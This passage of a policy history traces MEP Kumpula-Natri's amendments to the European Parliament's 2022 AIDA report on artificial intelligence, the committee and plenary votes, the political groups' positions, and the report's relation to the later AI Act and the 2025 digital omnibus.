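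In amendment 564, Kumpula-Natri and eight colleagues explained how public bodies come to depend on private AI companies. Administrations lack the money and staff to build their own systems, so they buy from companies. They may choose the cheapest product over one that is reliable and complies fully with data protection rules, or enter partnerships that leave them with much less control over the software.

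These three amendments don't mention employee monitoring or biometric identification, both of which Benifei spoke against in the spring of 2022. Amendment 565 condemns indiscriminate surveillance in terms broad enough to cover some workplace monitoring, but it concerns "citizens", and an employer who tracks only one warehouse's staff could argue that it doesn't apply.

The same amendment left out a passage where Voss had noted that EU companies sold authoritarian governments biometric systems that would be illegal to use in the EU. Six of Kumpula-Natri's nine co-signatories also signed a second amendment, which kept the passage and demanded a ban on such sales, and a group of Renew members asked for strict rules to prohibit them. She signed neither text, though that doesn't mean she opposed a ban.

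### Research and investment

One of her amendments concerns money. Voss wanted the EU to set up a leading AI research centre under Horizon Europe, its research programme, and to invest about €1 billion a year in it for ten years. The European Parliament list shows that members disagreed about where it should be. Voss and his EPP colleagues wanted to gather Europe's resources in one region, chosen by leading experts, hoping to attract foreign talent and private investment.

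Kumpula-Natri is listed first on amendment 1124, which kept the €1 billion a year but proposed a "distributed" centre built on existing and future regional centres of excellence. The centres would share a research roadmap, align national efforts and help keep talented people in Europe.

Henna Virkkunen, a Finnish member of the EPP, proposed the same network in almost identical words. The two Finns probably drew on a common source. They also shared an interest in a network, because a country the size of Finland could expect a place in one but might well lose a competition to host a single centre. Virkkunen also signed the EPP amendment for one region, so she too backed conflicting proposals.

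A single centre would let researchers share expensive equipment. It would also concentrate funding, and Voss's figures suggested that Europe was already spreading too little money over too many places. But a network could start with existing centres, and it would be easier to sell to 27 governments that all had to pay for it.

Kumpula-Natri also signed Benifei's amendment on the centre, in which he accepted the network but removed the €1 billion and asked only for a "more extensive" long-term investment plan. Her own amendment kept the full sum, so she was probably more willing than Benifei to commit the money. On this point her record favours investment as much as Voss's does.

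Other amendments she signed dealt with putting research into practice. Benifei wanted a smooth path from universities to industry and stressed the value of having them close together. Kaili asked for citizens' panels and for the public to help set research priorities. Both kept Voss's support for sandboxes, but Kumpula-Natri also signed an amendment removing his call for financial incentives to start pilot projects in member states.

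### The opening paragraph and the debate of January 2022

The committee debated the amendments on 13 January 2022. Luca Bertuzzi (2022) wrote in European Business Review that the report had a "rocky start" because progressive groups thought Voss's narrative focused too much on international competition and Europe's inevitable decline in it.

Kumpula-Natri had joined an attempt to change that narrative from the first line. Voss began by announcing a fourth industrial revolution, after those of steam, electricity and computers, powered by plentiful data and strong algorithms. With Benifei and Damian Boeselager of the Greens, she proposed a new opening, which said that digital technologies were transforming economies and societies at a dizzying speed, that AI could bring great benefits when people used it for the common good, and that the digital transition must fully respect fundamental rights.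 She and Benifei, the only S&D members to sign it, also signed an alternative with seven colleagues from their group. That version kept Voss's opening and only added computing power to the causes of the revolution.

The committee chose the milder option. The European Parliament's summary of its final report still begins with a fourth industrial revolution, now powered by data "combined with powerful algorithms and computing capacity". The addition was not due to Kumpula-Natri and her colleagues alone, because the EPP had also asked to mention computing power. The summary then moves directly to global competition.

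## The compromise, the votes and what followed

By 22 March 2022 the negotiators had agreed on the chapters that were still open in February. The committee voted remotely that morning and adopted all their compromises, so it did not vote separately on the amendments they covered, including any that Kumpula-Natri had signed.

### What the compromises did to her amendments

After a vote like this, nobody can safely credit any sentence of the report to a single member. In the plenary debate of 3 May, Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques complained that the negotiators who wrote the compromises were all men (European Parliament, *Verbatim report of proceedings of 3 May 2022*, 2024). She added that several women had contributed through amendments. Kumpula-Natri was one of these women.

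The European Parliament's short account of the roadmap, *The future of AI*, refers to support for "excellence centres" in the plural, which suggests that the research network in Kumpula-Natri's amendment 1124 fared better than the single centre Voss wanted. Her amendment may not be the reason, however, because Virkkunen had proposed the same network and Benifei had accepted it. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, also told the plenary that the Commission was already paying for such a network.

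Kumpula-Natri's influence on supervision is even harder to judge. The European Parliament's official summary of the committee's report includes a call for consistent coordination and enforcement across the EU, but mentions neither an agency nor a board. She had signed amendments for both, so almost any outcome would have matched an amendment she signed.

The best-documented change concerns the GDPR. According to *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence* (Bertuzzi, 2022), members from the left to the centre insisted on removing Voss's calls to reform the law, and the new wording followed the European data strategy. Kumpula-Natri had been Parliament's rapporteur on that strategy, so the report moved towards a position she had helped to write. But Bertuzzi does not name her, and Benifei or another negotiator could have pointed to the same strategy.

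Paragraph 129 illustrates how the bargaining worked. In amendment 837, Voss and his EPP colleagues had used the "pacing problem" to argue that courts and regulators act too late. The text that went to the plenary, quoted in a list of voting requests from the European Parliament (2022), kept the pacing problem but made it a reason for "effective ex post enforcement by courts and regulatory agencies", alongside action in advance. The paragraph also supported sandboxes, as the EPP wanted, while its call for enforcement could satisfy those who trusted regulators more than the EPP did.

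### The two roll-call votes

In the afternoon the committee adopted the whole text by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Kumpula-Natri voted in favour, as did Benifei, García del Blanco, Mikser, Dan Nica of Romania and Christel Schaldemose of Denmark. Sippel, the S&D's other vice-chair, is on the attendance list in Parliament's minutes but not in the roll call.

On 3 May the plenary adopted the resolution by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. Another 74 members did not vote.

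| Group | Committee: for | against | abstained | Plenary: for | against | abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 9 | 0 | 0 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D | 6 | 0 | 0 | 132 | 0 | 1 |
| Renew | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| Greens | 3 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 0 | 2 |
| Identity and Democracy (ID) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 22 | 2 | 34 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 51 |
| The Left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 8 |
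| Non-attached | 2 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 2 | 6 | 495 | 34 | 102 |

Kumpula-Natri was most likely one of the 132 S&D members who voted for the report. She had called it "a good report" in the debate that morning, and according to European Parliament figures, no S&D member voted against it.

The vote counts also help to explain the compromise. Even if the S&D and the Greens had both voted against the report, it would still have passed in the committee and in the plenary, provided everyone else had voted as they did. The two groups needed Renew to defeat it, so Voss had good reason to give way where Renew agreed with the left. The GDPR was probably such a case. Andrus Ansip, Renew's negotiator, told the plenary that Europe needed much better access to data, but that the GDPR was the only legal basis for processing it.

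Before the final vote, some groups asked for separate votes on parts of paragraphs. The Left's requests covered the statement that China's "standards activism" posed a challenge to the EU, the support for sandboxes, and several references to cooperation with the United States on trade and technology. The Greens' requests included passages on intellectual property and on 5G networks. The ECR and the Greens both asked to divide a paragraph that defended patents for AI developers and also favoured open-source software in public purchasing, presumably because they objected to different halves. These requests came from groups, so they are not evidence of Kumpula-Natri's own view of any passage.

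### Why some members refused their support

Pernando Barrena Arza, a Spanish member, explained in the plenary why The Left opposed the report. He welcomed some progress on the labour market, health, data privacy and digital skills. But he rejected what he called a flexible, business-friendly approach to risk, and a narrative that favoured the United States and treated China as a threat. He thought the report was weak on AI's use of energy and raw materials, and on concrete measures to bring more women into AI research. He most sharply criticised the passages on defence and policing, which called for closer cooperation with NATO and did not ban facial recognition or autonomous weapons. The Left tabled plenary amendments on these points. They presumably failed, since none of the group's members voted for the final text.

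Some of his criticism went too far. He said the report lacked regulation for high-risk cases, but the committee had called for strict additional legal safeguards for high-risk uses. He also regretted that the committee had rejected his group's proposal for cooperation through bodies such as the United Nations. Paragraph 265 does name the UN, the OECD and the Council of Europe as forums for cooperation on AI, but it does so after calling for an alliance with "like-minded partners", so he was right that the report didn't treat all countries as equal partners.

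The ECR, a conservative group, abstained for almost the opposite reason. After the committee vote its negotiator, the Belgian Geert Bourgeois, called the report a missed opportunity. He said the message "EU, wake up!" had been lost in compromises reflecting "the left's allergy" to competitiveness, as quoted by IEU Monitoring (2022). In the plenary Kosma Złotowski of Poland said the text lacked a clear message that Europe seriously wanted to join the technological race. Assita Kanko, speaking partly for Bourgeois, complained that most of the emphasis was on fundamental rights and regulation, and said the GDPR was causing companies too much uncertainty, which was close to the position Voss had given up.

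ID, on the nationalist right, was less united. Alessandra Basso of Italy said that her group had proposed amendments to reduce the risks of AI but had not persuaded everyone. She worried about free speech online, biased medical software and military systems that might override human decisions. She also mentioned a property company that lost money when its algorithm led it to overpay for houses, and then dismissed a quarter of its staff. Gilles Lebreton of France shared some of these worries but thanked Voss for supporting European research and smaller companies. The split seems to have been partly national. Of the 68 French members from all groups who voted, 60 backed the resolution, so most of the French ID members who voted must have backed it, while 29 Italians abstained.

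### How the supporters presented the result

All four of the large groups that supported the report welcomed parts of it. Voss repeated in May that the EU could now take the lead, but he told the plenary that Parliament could have been braver or even more revolutionary. The report asked for more money, but its main investment target was not new. Susana Solís Pérez, a Spanish member of Renew, said it called for public and private investment of at least €20 billion a year. Vestager told the same sitting that this was already the Commission's ambition, and that Europe had reached about €14 billion. There was no guarantee that governments or investors would meet the target.

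Two years later, the EPP Group (2024) wrote that its members had played a "significant role" in AIDA. That is fair, since Voss drafted the report and, according to Bertuzzi, kept his text on risk-based regulation, sandboxes and police use of AI. He lost on the GDPR. Bertuzzi also reports that the negotiators removed the warning that Europe could become a "digital colony" of China, but Voss used the phrase again in his plenary speech. Some of the gloomy tone remained in the text. Solís Pérez quoted a passage about the risk that others would replace European values globally, that European companies would be marginalised and that living standards would fall drastically.

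Renew presented the report almost as its own programme. The ALDE Party's *European Parliament endorses roadmap for EU leadership on AI* (2022) opened with the statement that "Renew Europe calls for a regulatory framework" in the final report. The Commission had proposed such a framework more than a year earlier, so the report could support the idea but had hardly originated it. Tudorache's claim that AIDA had taken sides in geopolitics was better supported. Paragraph 265, on an alliance of like-minded partners, is evidence for it, as is The Left's complaint about the same approach.

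Damian Boeselager of the Greens claimed credit for strong language on giving researchers, start-ups and smaller companies access to the AI economy and to training data. The official summaries partly support his claim, as they mention wider data sharing and lighter administrative burdens for small firms and researchers. But Voss and Kumpula-Natri had both raised the concentration of data before, so the Greens were pressing a concern that others already shared.

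The MEP Kim Van Sparrentak said that Parliament was sending a strong signal for a law to protect workers from AI. She described delivery drivers, shop assistants and call-centre staff whose employers tracked their movements or even their emotions. Benifei and García del Blanco cited the same demand as a success for the S&D. Paragraph 205 called for "a legislative initiative on AI in the workplace", although someone had asked for a separate vote on that part. The call appears in a paragraph about digital skills and does not specify what employers should no longer be allowed to do. García del Blanco said that the law should end surveillance at work, which goes well beyond what paragraph 205 asks for.

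The S&D did not claim to have secured a ban on biometric recognition. Bertuzzi writes that the negotiators had kept the "thorny issue" of facial recognition out of the report. On 3 May the group promised to keep fighting for a ban, while Benifei, in the chamber, asked only for action against possible abuses of real-time recognition in public places. Mangin's *European Parliament sets out a roadmap to 2030* reports that several members raised facial recognition and surveillance in the debate.

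García del Blanco called the report "very balanced" and pointed out that many of the amendments had come from his group. The number of amendments is a measure of the S&D's effort rather than its success. Bertuzzi was probably more accurate in describing a text that the negotiators had substantially redrafted but that still emphasised the potential benefits of AI, as Voss had intended. The S&D and its allies were more successful at removing passages they disliked than at changing the report's general direction.

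Kumpula-Natri's speech was warmer and less partisan. She said she was proud of the results and thanked the chair and the negotiators. She argued that Europe needed to "sail not drift" in technological development, and that politicians should start from the kind of society they wanted, because AI could only be a tool. She cited the report's concern that imbalances of power might harm democracy. She also said that "we condemned AI surveillance in the working place" and mentioned a related concern about schools.

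Her known amendments on surveillance had not dealt with employers, but in the second example she publicly joined the S&D's criticism of monitoring at work, though she did not ask for a ban. Voss's draft had raised the same concern, so the example does not show a victory over him. Throughout the speech she said "we" and did not claim any passage as her own.

### Supervision and data in later law

The AI Act of 2024 settled the choice between an agency and a board by combining elements of both. It created a European AI Board, with one representative from each member state, to advise and coordinate. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not a separate agency, supervises general-purpose AI models, while national authorities enforce most of the other rules. Companies have no seat on the Board, but they can join researchers and civil society in an advisory forum.

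It is unclear whether AIDA influenced this arrangement. Parliament expected the report to contribute to its work on the AI Act, according to the press release republished by IEU Monitoring. But several parliamentary officials told Bertuzzi at the time that the connection should not be exaggerated, and some of Voss's colleagues accused him of trying to link the two files.

The argument about data protection returned on 19 November 2025, when the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. It wanted to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data in some situations and confirm that companies could rely on a "legitimate interest" to use such data to develop AI. It also proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and giving the AI Office more supervisory powers. Voss had made a similar complaint about data protection in 2021, but that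 does not show that the Commission's plans came from AIDA. The proposals needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council to become law.
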